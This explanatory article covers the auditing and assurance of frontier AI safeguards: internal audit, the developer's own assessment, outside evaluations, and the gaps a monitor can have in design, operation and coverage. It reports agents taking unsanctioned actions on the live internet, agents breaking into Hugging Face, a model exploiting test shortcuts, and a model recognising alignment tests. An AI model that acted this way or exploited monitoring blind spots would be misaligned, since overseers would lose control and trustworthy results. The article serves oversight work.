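# Independent assessment, internal audit and self-assessment of the most capable AI systems

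## Controls, maturity and the three kinds of assessor

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems maintain safeguards against people misusing or stealing a system, and against the system behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Customers, regulators and insurers mostly cannot watch those safeguards at work, so they rely on somebody's judgement that the safeguards exist and work. That judgement may come from the team that runs the safeguards, an internal audit department that answers to the board, or an outside party with no stake in the result. Accountants, bank supervisors and security engineers developed most of the vocabulary for comparing these assessors before anyone applied it to AI, and several of the words have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

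### Which systems count

A highest-capability system is a general-purpose AI model, or a system built on one, at or near the state of the art. Most writers on the subject call it "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad suite of general benchmarks. It uses capability as the test, rather than computing power or money spent, because capability bears more directly on risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Jonas Schuett, 2024) requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under either definition, an unaltered model can drop out of the category when more capable ones appear.

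Neither definition mentions public release, and there are good reasons to leave it out. A developer runs many models at once. Brundage and colleagues list research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A company may also restrict a model to its own staff because it is dangerous. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that harm can begin before launch, when someone inside misuses a model, an intruder steals it, or an autonomous system does damage. A thief who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) gets the model without the filters the company adds to the public version. Yet Gomez and colleagues found that external checks at the time largely did not cover this internal use before release.

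### A control, and what to ask about it

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a control broadly, as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals. For checking controls, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a control is a measure that should prevent, detect or correct a specified failure.

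Suppose a developer uses AI agents inside the company. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run code, open files and send messages during a long task. The developer worries that an agent might copy data it shouldn't access, or turn off a security setting that blocks it. So the developer adds a monitor, a separate program that reads the record of each agent's actions, scores how suspicious they are and sends anything above a threshold to an employee who can stop the run. The specified failure is a harmful action by an agent, and the monitor is a control meant to detect it.

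Auditors use the term "design effectiveness" for whether a monitor would catch the failure if everyone carried out the procedure as written. A monitor that reads only the agent's own summary of its work has a design fault, because the summary may leave out the one command that matters. So does a monitor that sends its alerts at midnight to a mailbox that staff don't open until nine.

A well-designed control can still fail in use. Auditors use the term "operating effectiveness" for whether a control worked as designed throughout the period. The monitor may have crashed for a weekend in May. An engineer tired of false alarms may have raised the threshold for ten days, or reviewers may have closed alerts without reading them. A test on the day of the assessor's visit will not reveal any of this. For Gomez and colleagues, the main attraction of auditing the systems around a model is that the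 auditor checks whether logging and monitoring work in live use, whereas an evaluation would use a controlled setting.

A further question is coverage, meaning whether the monitor reached every system it should have. For example, a monitor might be well designed and never fail on the platform where product engineers launch their agents, while a research team launches its own from a separate cluster that has no monitor. Coverage deserves its own question, even though this gap could be classed as a failure of operation, because the monitor's log will never show it. The log lists only the runs the monitor reviewed, so an assessor needs another source to find the rest.

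Some invented figures show how the answers combine. Suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions it reads, runs 98 per cent of the time and covers 80 per cent of agent runs. If harmful actions are spread evenly across runs and hours, it catches 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.80 of them, or about 71 per cent. But they may well be spread unevenly. If half of them happen in the unmonitored fifth of runs, where researchers try newer models with looser permissions, the share drops to 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.50, or about 44 per cent, even though the monitor still flags the same proportion of the harmful actions it reads.

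### What a maturity level leaves out

Boards and managers often want a single score for each control, and a maturity scale provides one. These scales usually have four or five levels. At the lowest level, people do the task only when someone remembers to. Higher levels require a written procedure with a named owner, then evidence that staff follow it routinely. At the highest level, the company also measures the results and adjusts the control in response.

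The monitor on the engineers' platform might deserve the top mark on a five-level scale, because it has an owner, a manual, weekly figures and regular tuning. But that mark describes only how well the team runs the monitor on that platform, and the assessment may have left out the research cluster. Including the cluster does not necessarily help. If the platform scores 5 and the cluster scores 1, and the scores are weighted by share of agent runs, the company scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A director who reads "4.2 out of 5" will probably picture a good monitor with small flaws everywhere, and is unlikely to realize that a fifth of the company's agent runs are unmonitored.

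Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when somebody treats a finding about one part of a company as if it settled the risk of the whole. In one of their examples, an audit correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere. They also point out that a result can stop describing the system in use after a company enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes which model handles a request. In the monitor's case, the change could be giving agents access to a payment system whose records the monitor does not read. A maturity level is therefore hard to use without a date and a list of the systems assessed, even if the assessment was careful.

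### The three lines, and the assessor beyond them

It also matters who gives the rating. According to Schuett, most listed companies use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a seller of risk-management software, traces the idea to at least 2003, when Britain's Financial Services Authority noted that many firms already had "three lines of defence". The IIA popularised the model internationally in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. On 8 July 2026, it replaced its earlier paper with a new version, issued as one of its *Statements of Position*. Protecht found no material change in the model, and Doug Mims also reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) that the core structure remains.

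The first line consists of the people who do the work and own its risks. In the example, these are the engineers who deploy the agents and keep the monitor running. The second line consists of specialists who oversee risk. Here, that is a safety or security team that decides what the monitor must catch, studies the alert figures and challenges the engineers when something looks wrong. They can be tough critics, but they remain part of management. In its earlier paper, the IIA described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A judgement from either group is therefore a self-assessment, because the engineers run the control and the risk team helps to manage it.

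Internal audit is the third line. It reports to the board, which hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and can meet that executive without management present. Internal auditors do not choose the monitor's threshold or fix its faults. Under the IIA's model, they also do not give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for, so an auditor who helped to run the monitor last year cannot give assurance on it now. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that account.

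The lines describe roles, which may not match the teams on an organisation chart. One team can hold both first- and second-line duties, and in a young company the person who tunes the monitor may also write the report on how well it works. The term "internal audit" can also be confusing because, as Schuett notes, people outside corporate governance use it for any audit that insiders carry out. A developer's own safety researchers may test the monitor rigorously and honestly, but if they answer to the executives who launch the product, they are not internal audit in the strict sense. Conversely, Gomez and colleagues allow that a company may hire an outside firm to do some or all of its internal audit work, though the function still belongs to the company and serves its board.

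An external assessor, which the IIA calls an "external assurance provider", is outside all three lines. A company may use one to meet legal or regulatory expectations, or because its board or management wants an extra opinion. Schuett considers these parties more independent than internal audit and counts supervisory authorities among them. Schuett also mentions a different scheme, by Birhane and colleagues, which classifies auditors by whether they have a contract with the company. Under that scheme, METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, would be an internal auditor.

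Adding assessors does not necessarily widen coverage. The engineers, the risk team, internal audit and an outside firm could all examine the monitor on the main platform without any of them asking about the research cluster. The IIA's professional standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance, partly to expose such gaps, but practice lags behind. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Only 9 per cent reported a mature effort to integrate assurance across functions, and 60 per cent of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. The respondents were assessing their own organisations, so the 9 per cent may be too high.

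### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

Brundage and colleagues define "audit" more strictly than news reports and company announcements, which often use the word for any outside look at an AI system. They use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing properties of a model, a system or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. In an audit, which may draw on both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. This definition would equally suit an internal auditor, although the paper argues for outside audits and several of its co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems.

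A red-team exercise is narrower, with people playing the attacker and looking for a way past a safeguard. A certification is a formal statement that an organisation meets a published standard within a stated scope. The differences for the monitor are as follows.

| Activity | What the assessor would do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Measure whether the agents can do serious damage, or hide their actions from a monitor | Whether the monitor is running |
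| Red-team exercise | Steer agents into harmful acts and count how many go unflagged | Attacks that nobody tried, and systems that nobody attacked |
| Certification | Check the company's monitoring process against a published standard | Anything outside the standard or the stated scope |
| Audit | Compare the claim "we monitor all internal agents" with run records, alerts and interviews | Whatever the scope and the depth of testing did not reach |

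Most of the outside work that AI developers commission belongs in the first three rows. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's tests for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research's for scheming and deception, and Irregular's for offensive cyber skills, as well as ISO and SOC 2 security credentials. As of December 2025, they found little evidence that assurance extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with developers' own safety frameworks. Schuett notes that METR regards itself as a research organisation, not an auditor.

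### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is one national edition. The IAASB, the international board that sets the standard, recognises two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, so two auditors can examine the same monitor, find nothing wrong and still give readers very different grounds for confidence.

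Reasonable assurance is the higher level. According to Ciferi's online guide to the standard, it aims to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level through extensive procedures, so that the assessor can state the conclusion positively, such as "the monitor operated effectively from April to June". For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and words the conclusion more cautiously, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the monitor did not operate effectively". For reasonable assurance, the assessor might obtain an independent list of agent runs, draw a sample and repeat the reviewers' work. For limited assurance, it might be enough to conduct an interview, read the written procedure and look at the alert figures. A hurried reader could easily think the two conclusions offer the same assurance.

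The level of assurance describes the work behind a conclusion, regardless of who did it. The IIA expects internal auditors to offer either level, according to the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. A high level of assurance does not mean that a control is good. Brundage and colleagues observe that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They divide the range for AI more finely, into four AI Assurance Levels.

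Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job that auditors have. An auditor's report that the monitor worked from April to June does not guarantee that no agent did harm in those months, and it does not cover July.

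## The case for assessment by the developer

Assurance at any level requires someone to gain access to the system, understand it and test it. The developer's own staff can do all of that before anyone else, and developers argue from this head start that the main judgement should stay in-house. The Frontier Model Forum, which calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), has set out this position at length. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, so it speaks for the companies that an outside assessor would examine.

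The main document is the Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). The Forum writes that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes and corporate governance. Under the safety frameworks that its members publish, internal teams typically make two judgements. The first is whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders may contribute evidence at either stage, but the company makes the decision.

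### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

The Forum first argues that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and of how they developed them. For the agent monitor, the engineers know which platforms exist, when the log format changed and why someone raised the alert threshold in May. An outsider has to learn all this, mostly from the same engineers.

Some tests also need equipment and skills that few outsiders have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further, OpenAI's staff tried to do so themselves and measured the result. The company judged that organisations outside the major labs rarely had the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods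 and results instead. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of the assessors' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

A developer could fairly conclude from an investigation in the summer of 2026 that outsiders struggle to master an advanced AI system in the time they get. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers went to OpenAI later that summer to investigate. They had six days on site over three visits, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. However, the researchers could stay only as long as OpenAI invited them to,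 so some of their difficulty came from the terms of access.

Assessment by the developer is also faster. An employee can test a new version of a model as soon as it exists, and again after every change, while an outsider first needs a confidentiality agreement, secure access and an agreed scope. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors only models that it intends to release or that are ready for production, though it provides deeper access when an evaluation requires it. But a model can do harm well before that point, during internal use. A company that needed an outside verdict on every version before its own staff could use it would spend much of its time waiting.

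Outside conclusions can also go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. Staff who work on the monitor every day could repeat a check the following week. Still, OpenAI has given outside labs early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, so the need for speed doesn't rule out outside assessment.

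Outside assessment creates security risks, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief might get them from. Outside testers may also need a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. Test results can be dangerous too, since a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen contains information that the safeguards are meant to withhold. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone get around them, and it favors giving assessors only the minimum information they need. Soni and Mehraj note that AI companies also fear that evaluators working on their premises could take commercial secrets to rivals.

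Supporters of outside audits accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential", but they conclude that someone independent should examine the evidence under secure conditions because the public can't. The METR and Redwood review suggests how this could work. OpenAI had the two researchers accompanied on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. Secrecy is therefore a better argument for controlling an assessor's access than for refusing it.

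### What the Forum would have outsiders do

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments serve three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmatory review, an outsider checks whether the developer's own work supports its conclusion. The reviewer can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring, which can expose a scoring mistake or a result that changes when someone rewords a prompt slightly. The reviewer can also examine the method without running anything, for example by checking whether the questions cover the hardest steps in making a weapon or only general microbiology. Finally, the reviewer can trace the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe enough, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

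To check robustness, the outsider tests the same claim with independent methods. A biologist might devise new tasks, or a red team might attack the safeguards. Using a different method matters most when the developer's test is sound but measures the wrong thing. If the developer used only written questions, but the real danger was that the model could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, running the written test again would produce the same reassuring score. A reviewer of the method might notice the omission, but measuring how much it mattered would require a different test.

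The Forum acknowledges the limits of both. Reviewing a method will not catch errors that appear only when the test runs, and a review of the safety argument relies on documents that describe the intended design, which may differ from what the company operates. Such a review provides some evidence of what auditors call design effectiveness, but very little of operating effectiveness. Independent testing takes a lot of time, the quality of assessors varies, and even expert attackers may miss a method that someone discovers after release.

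Supplementation adds expertise or staff. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the developer uses internally. This can be very useful, but the specialist does not have to judge any of the developer's conclusions, so a company could truthfully announce that outside experts took part in its safety testing even if none of them had checked its claims. The Forum also allows a developer's employees to carry out open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessment. The assessors would still work for the developer, though they would be using a different method.

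According to the Forum, targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and robustness testing may help as a model approaches one. This seems proportionate. However, the developer's own tests will often be used to measure that distance, so if they underestimate the model's capabilities, the model will also receive less of the outside scrutiny that might have corrected the mistake.

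The Forum's argument is also limited to tests of models and their safeguards. Its report leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance, so it does not settle whether an outsider should check that a monitor covered every agent run in a quarter. The Forum acknowledged that there were no technical standards for these assessments and planned a further publication relating its three functions to the terms that other industries use. As of September 2026, no such publication appeared on the Forum's *Publications* page.

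### What OpenAI asks of an outside evaluation

Another reason to rely on insiders is that an outsider can easily run a test badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives guidance on avoiding this. Much of it concerns the "harness", the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and retries failed actions. A capable model can look harmless if it has a poor harness or can use too few tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. In one cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound.

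The right set-up depends on the claim being tested. To find out what a model can do at its best, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and the budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could plausibly manage. OpenAI wants reports to contain six kinds of detail, subject to security and confidentiality. For an outside test of the agent monitor, those details might look like this.

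| Detail | What the evaluator would report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor flags harmful acts even when an agent tries to hide them |
| Content of the test | The kinds of harmful act that the agents attempted |
| Tested system | The model, its tools and harness, and the monitor's version and alert threshold |
| Budget | The number of attempts, the time and the cost |
| Elicitation | How the evaluator drew out the strongest attempts, and how closely they resembled real use |
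| Validity checks | Whether agents refused the task, cheated or acted differently because they recognised a test |

The validity checks can change a result substantially. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples from this test its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised that its alignment was being tested.

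These requests are reasonable and give some support to the developer's position, because its staff should know best how to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI now sends evaluators advice on this and asks those testing its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its coding agent. But METR and Apollo, both outsiders, made the two careful corrections that OpenAI holds up as examples. A developer's internal tests need the same six details. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its ability to do so, and that tendency is what many people most want an outsider to check.

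### When outside tests go wrong

Outside testing can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners, AISI and the security company Irregular, had found OpenAI's models acting beyond the intended limits of cyber evaluations. Evaluators may lower a model's safeguards in such tests to measure its underlying ability, so a mistake in the test environment matters more than it would in ordinary use.

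AISI reported in its own *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in 10 of 122 test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence that it caused harm. But it admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. At Irregular, an error in setting up a test led a model to attack a real website.

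One outside tester may work for several developers, so one mistake can affect all of them. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to a single underlying fault, according to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A pause at one tester can also leave several developers without its evaluations. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could not resume most of its activity until around the start of October, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

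These are real drawbacks, and a developer that hands over a model with lowered safeguards is right to ask how the tester will contain it. But these drawbacks do not show that developers would have done better. SC Media notes that the July break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own internal evaluations. Keeping the work in-house would therefore not have removed the danger. OpenAI itself said that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and it promised to review how it identifies high-risk outside tests and agrees on their scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

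### What developers concede

Developers do not claim that their staff find everything. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that outside assessments help to protect against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation". That July, it began working on the security of its agents with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). METR and Redwood also found several new flaws in the monitoring system they reviewed in 2026. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November, it said they might "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

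The developer still often makes the main judgement. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, criticises the safety frameworks of five large developers for sometimes lacking "genuinely independent audits".

That arrangement is sound only if staff report accurately on the controls they run, though they need not find every flaw. Their knowledge and speed help them learn about a control, but a director or regulator learns only what they pass on. An engineer may know about the unmonitored research cluster and not mention it because the form covered only the main platform. A confirmatory reviewer working from the same form could find every answer correct. Secrecy adds to the problem because fewer people can notice what is missing. If staff tend to rate their own controls too highly, their better knowledge of the system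 will do little to help the people who rely on the rating.

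## The case for an internal audit function

The directors who receive the engineers' rating of their monitor have few ways to check it. Many work part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from the executives they oversee. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that leading AI developers should give their boards a source of information that does not pass through those executives. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Schuett's 2024 article revises that paper and keeps its main argument.

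### Why the auditors answer to the board

Directors face what economists would call a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives manage it, know far more about it and may have reasons to play it down. Schuett gives the example of a head of research whose career would benefit from the release of a new model.

If internal auditors worked for the head of research or the chief executive, management could drop an awkward audit from the plan or soften the report. Schuett therefore considers it essential that they report directly to the board, ideally to its audit committee. Executives still hear the findings but cannot interfere with the work. He also recommends a written charter that entitles the auditors to read documents, attend meetings and question staff. If a manager refuses, the chief audit executive can report the refusal to the board,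 which can take it up with senior management.

The auditors might test the company's risk management by recalculating a risk estimate from scratch, or by asking an engineer to break a policy and seeing whether anyone notices. They could check the agent monitor by running an agent in each place where staff use agents, having it copy a harmless planted file, and waiting for the alerts. If no alert came from the research cluster, the board would learn of a gap in monitoring that was not apparent from a score of 4.2 out of 5.

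### What Schuett claims, and how good the evidence is

The main benefit Schuett claims is that internal audit would find weak practices that otherwise go unnoticed. For example, a developer may never test for some dangerous capabilities, and the people who built a model may explain away a worrying result. Schuett suggests that auditors examine how the company chooses its tests and challenge biased interpretations when staff discuss the results.

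He would also have auditors check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. In 2024, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings and read the records to find out whether anyone had seriously considered that they might not be.

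Schuett also expects boards to make better decisions if they have better information. As a cautionary example, he cites OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 after directors reportedly came to feel he had withheld important information. He does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. Another possible benefit is that an engineer who saw danger signs in a model, and whose manager threatened to fire them, could confidentially tell the auditors. Internal auditors do not usually have this role, but they are more independent of management than most colleagues the engineer could approach.

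Finally, Schuett thinks that an internal audit team would make a developer look more responsible to regulators and business partners. This mainly benefits the company, and it might do so even if the audits were poor. Schuett acknowledges a similar concern about outside audits, that looking audited may add more to an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit does.

There is little evidence for these benefits. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and improved financial performance, but the 2023 paper concedes that these findings do not match the benefits it claims and may not carry over to AI companies. It also cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 86 per cent agreed that AGI developers should have an internal audit team, but the survey measures opinion, not results. The revised article no longer lists the lack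 of evidence among its limitations, though it calls for empirical research once a developer has set up such a team.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit could delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, and fixing them could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such delays can be in a company's own interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

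Two of Schuett's other concerns are harder to answer. One is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he calls outside assessors an important complement. The other is that few candidates know both AI and auditing. A developer can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and he recommends a mix of both.

### From a list of risks to an audit plan

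Gomez and colleagues turn the idea of an internal audit function into a working design, partly to help companies implement Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which concerns responsibility for managing systemic risk. Auditors would follow a five-stage process and concentrate on the areas where the most risk remains after controls, instead of visiting every department in turn.

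The auditors first learn what the company is trying to achieve and how much risk it will accept, using sources such as strategic plans, board materials and its safety framework. They then rank the risks by likelihood and impact in a register. In the sample register, whose entries are illustrative, theft of a model's weights by a state scores 15, while insiders' misuse of an unreleased model scores 8 and has no date of last assessment. In practice, a risk may score low because nobody has examined it closely, and auditors may then neglect it because its score is low.

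The third stage is to build the audit universe, the full list of systems, processes and units that the auditors could examine. Gomez and colleagues do this by tracing how a risk could lead to harm and marking each point where a control should interrupt it. Suppose the risk is that an outsider uses a model to launch a major cyberattack. The company's tests should first reveal the model's hacking ability, and filters should block harmful answers. If those fail, monitoring should detect the misuse and an incident team should contain it. The list includes each of these controls and the process for deciding whether to release the model.

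This method is better at finding controls than at finding overlooked places where agents run. Auditors who trace how an agent could copy secret data will certainly list the monitor, but they will list the research cluster only if they learn from a person or a record that agents run there. If the cluster is missing from the audit universe, it cannot enter the audit plan, however risky it is.

In the fourth stage, the chief audit executive chooses units from the audit universe and proposes a plan to the board, usually for the next 12 months. The sample plan allows 100 days for an audit of cyber capability tests, 100 for safety filters and 80 for incident response. By comparison, Schuett suggests engagements of two to four weeks with at least two people, or about 20 to 40 working days in total, and a starting team of two auditors plus the chief audit executive. If the sample plan counts days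 of one auditor's time, two auditors each working 220 days a year could complete only four or five such audits. Most of the universe would go unaudited in any given year, so the board also needs to see what the plan leaves out.

In the last stage, the auditors test whether each control is well designed and works in practice, report their findings to management and the board, and later check the fixes. In one sample finding, the company deleted incident logs under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate. The auditors recommend keeping records of flagged sessions for longer, and the report names who is responsible for the fix.

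### Models, surrounding systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels, which auditors can also combine. They rate them as follows.

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast conclusions go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Capability tests, refusals and safety filters | High | High | Fast |
| Surrounding systems | Access, logging, monitoring, weight security and incident response | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
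| Governance | Release decisions, escalation and board oversight | Low | Low | Slowly |
| All three together | The whole chain from model to board | High | Medium | Slowly |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly convincing. A model audit needs scarce specialists and may force the company to repeat tests before a release. Its results also soon become outdated as people find new ways around safeguards. Auditors of the surrounding systems can use established methods from IT security, and those systems change more slowly. A governance audit relies mainly on interviews and documents.

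Auditing only governance is the cheapest option, but it can also be the most misleading. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, which might have satisfied a governance auditor, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. The other levels have gaps too. Auditors of the surrounding systems can check whether the company would notice someone getting past a model's safeguards, but not how often people succeed. Model-level controls do nothing to stop a thief from copying the weights.

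Conclusions about governance may also become outdated sooner than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that new teams can depart from established procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers and found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. An auditor's finding that a company followed last year's framework is therefore little evidence that the current one is adequate.

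### In-house, co-sourced or outsourced

An in-house team knows the company well and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside. A developer also has plenty of technical staff who could join the team, though the rule against auditing one's own recent work would apply to them.

An outsourced team is quick to set up and brings experience from other companies. But it has to learn the developer's systems, requires the developer to share more sensitive information externally than any other arrangement, and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer consultancy or tools. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside provider, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

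Under co-sourcing, the company keeps its own chief audit executive and hires specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues think this offers the best balance, partly because the chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive files from the specialists. They point to METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence. That kept the evidence secure, but METR had to trust the responses. Co-sourcing would solve this problem only if the internal auditors checked the evidence the specialists could not see.

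### How often to audit, and what auditors may see

An internal audit function has one schedule for revising its plan and another for auditing each area. The IIA requires internal auditors to reassess risks at least once a year and recommends reviewing the plan quarterly. Revising the plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time, so it costs much less than another audit. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates the minimum for frontier developers, and they give an example of how quickly priorities can change. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

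In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models appeared roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between annual audits. They therefore suggest auditing the riskiest areas more often, especially after a serious incident. But each audit takes time from safety and engineering staff, who must answer questions and find documents and may also be repairing the last fault.

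A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance, but it can address issues the audit plan did not anticipate. Alternatively, continuous auditing uses software to test controls automatically. Microsoft's *Internal Audit*, a promotional overview, describes AI agents that check every item in high-risk data sets and reports that the median time to issue an audit report fell from three weeks to two. Checking every item avoids sampling uncertainty if the data set is complete. Somebody also has to audit the software, and Gomez and colleagues recognise that this could lead to an infinite regress. For the agent monitor, a sensible mix might be an automatic check that it is running, a rapid review after any major change to the agents' permissions, and a full audit once a year.

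Internal auditors normally expect unrestricted access to information. At an AI developer, this could mean giving more people access to model weights, so Gomez and colleagues propose two tiers. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would examine weights, attack logs and detailed incident evidence in a "clean room" with no outside network, where they could not copy anything out and the company would log everything they did. The company could also limit how long they had access and how many queries they made, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

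Restricted access limits the conclusions auditors can draw. Without interviews and incident records, they can judge how a control should work but not whether it works that way in practice. Without technical logs, they cannot confirm that the monitor recorded everything it should have. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors in this position should offer only limited assurance and explain what they were unable to examine.

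### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published little about whether they have an internal audit function. In 2023, Schuett found from company filings that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia seemed to have internal audit teams, as most public companies do. He found no public sign of one at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. In 2024, he wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have one, though he noted that some might not have disclosed theirs.

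Later reviewers looked for signs that internal auditors were involved in governing AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) scored Anthropic at 25 per cent on this point and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI at zero. Seven of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The two assessments use the same numbering and nearly the same criteria, so they should not count as independent checks.

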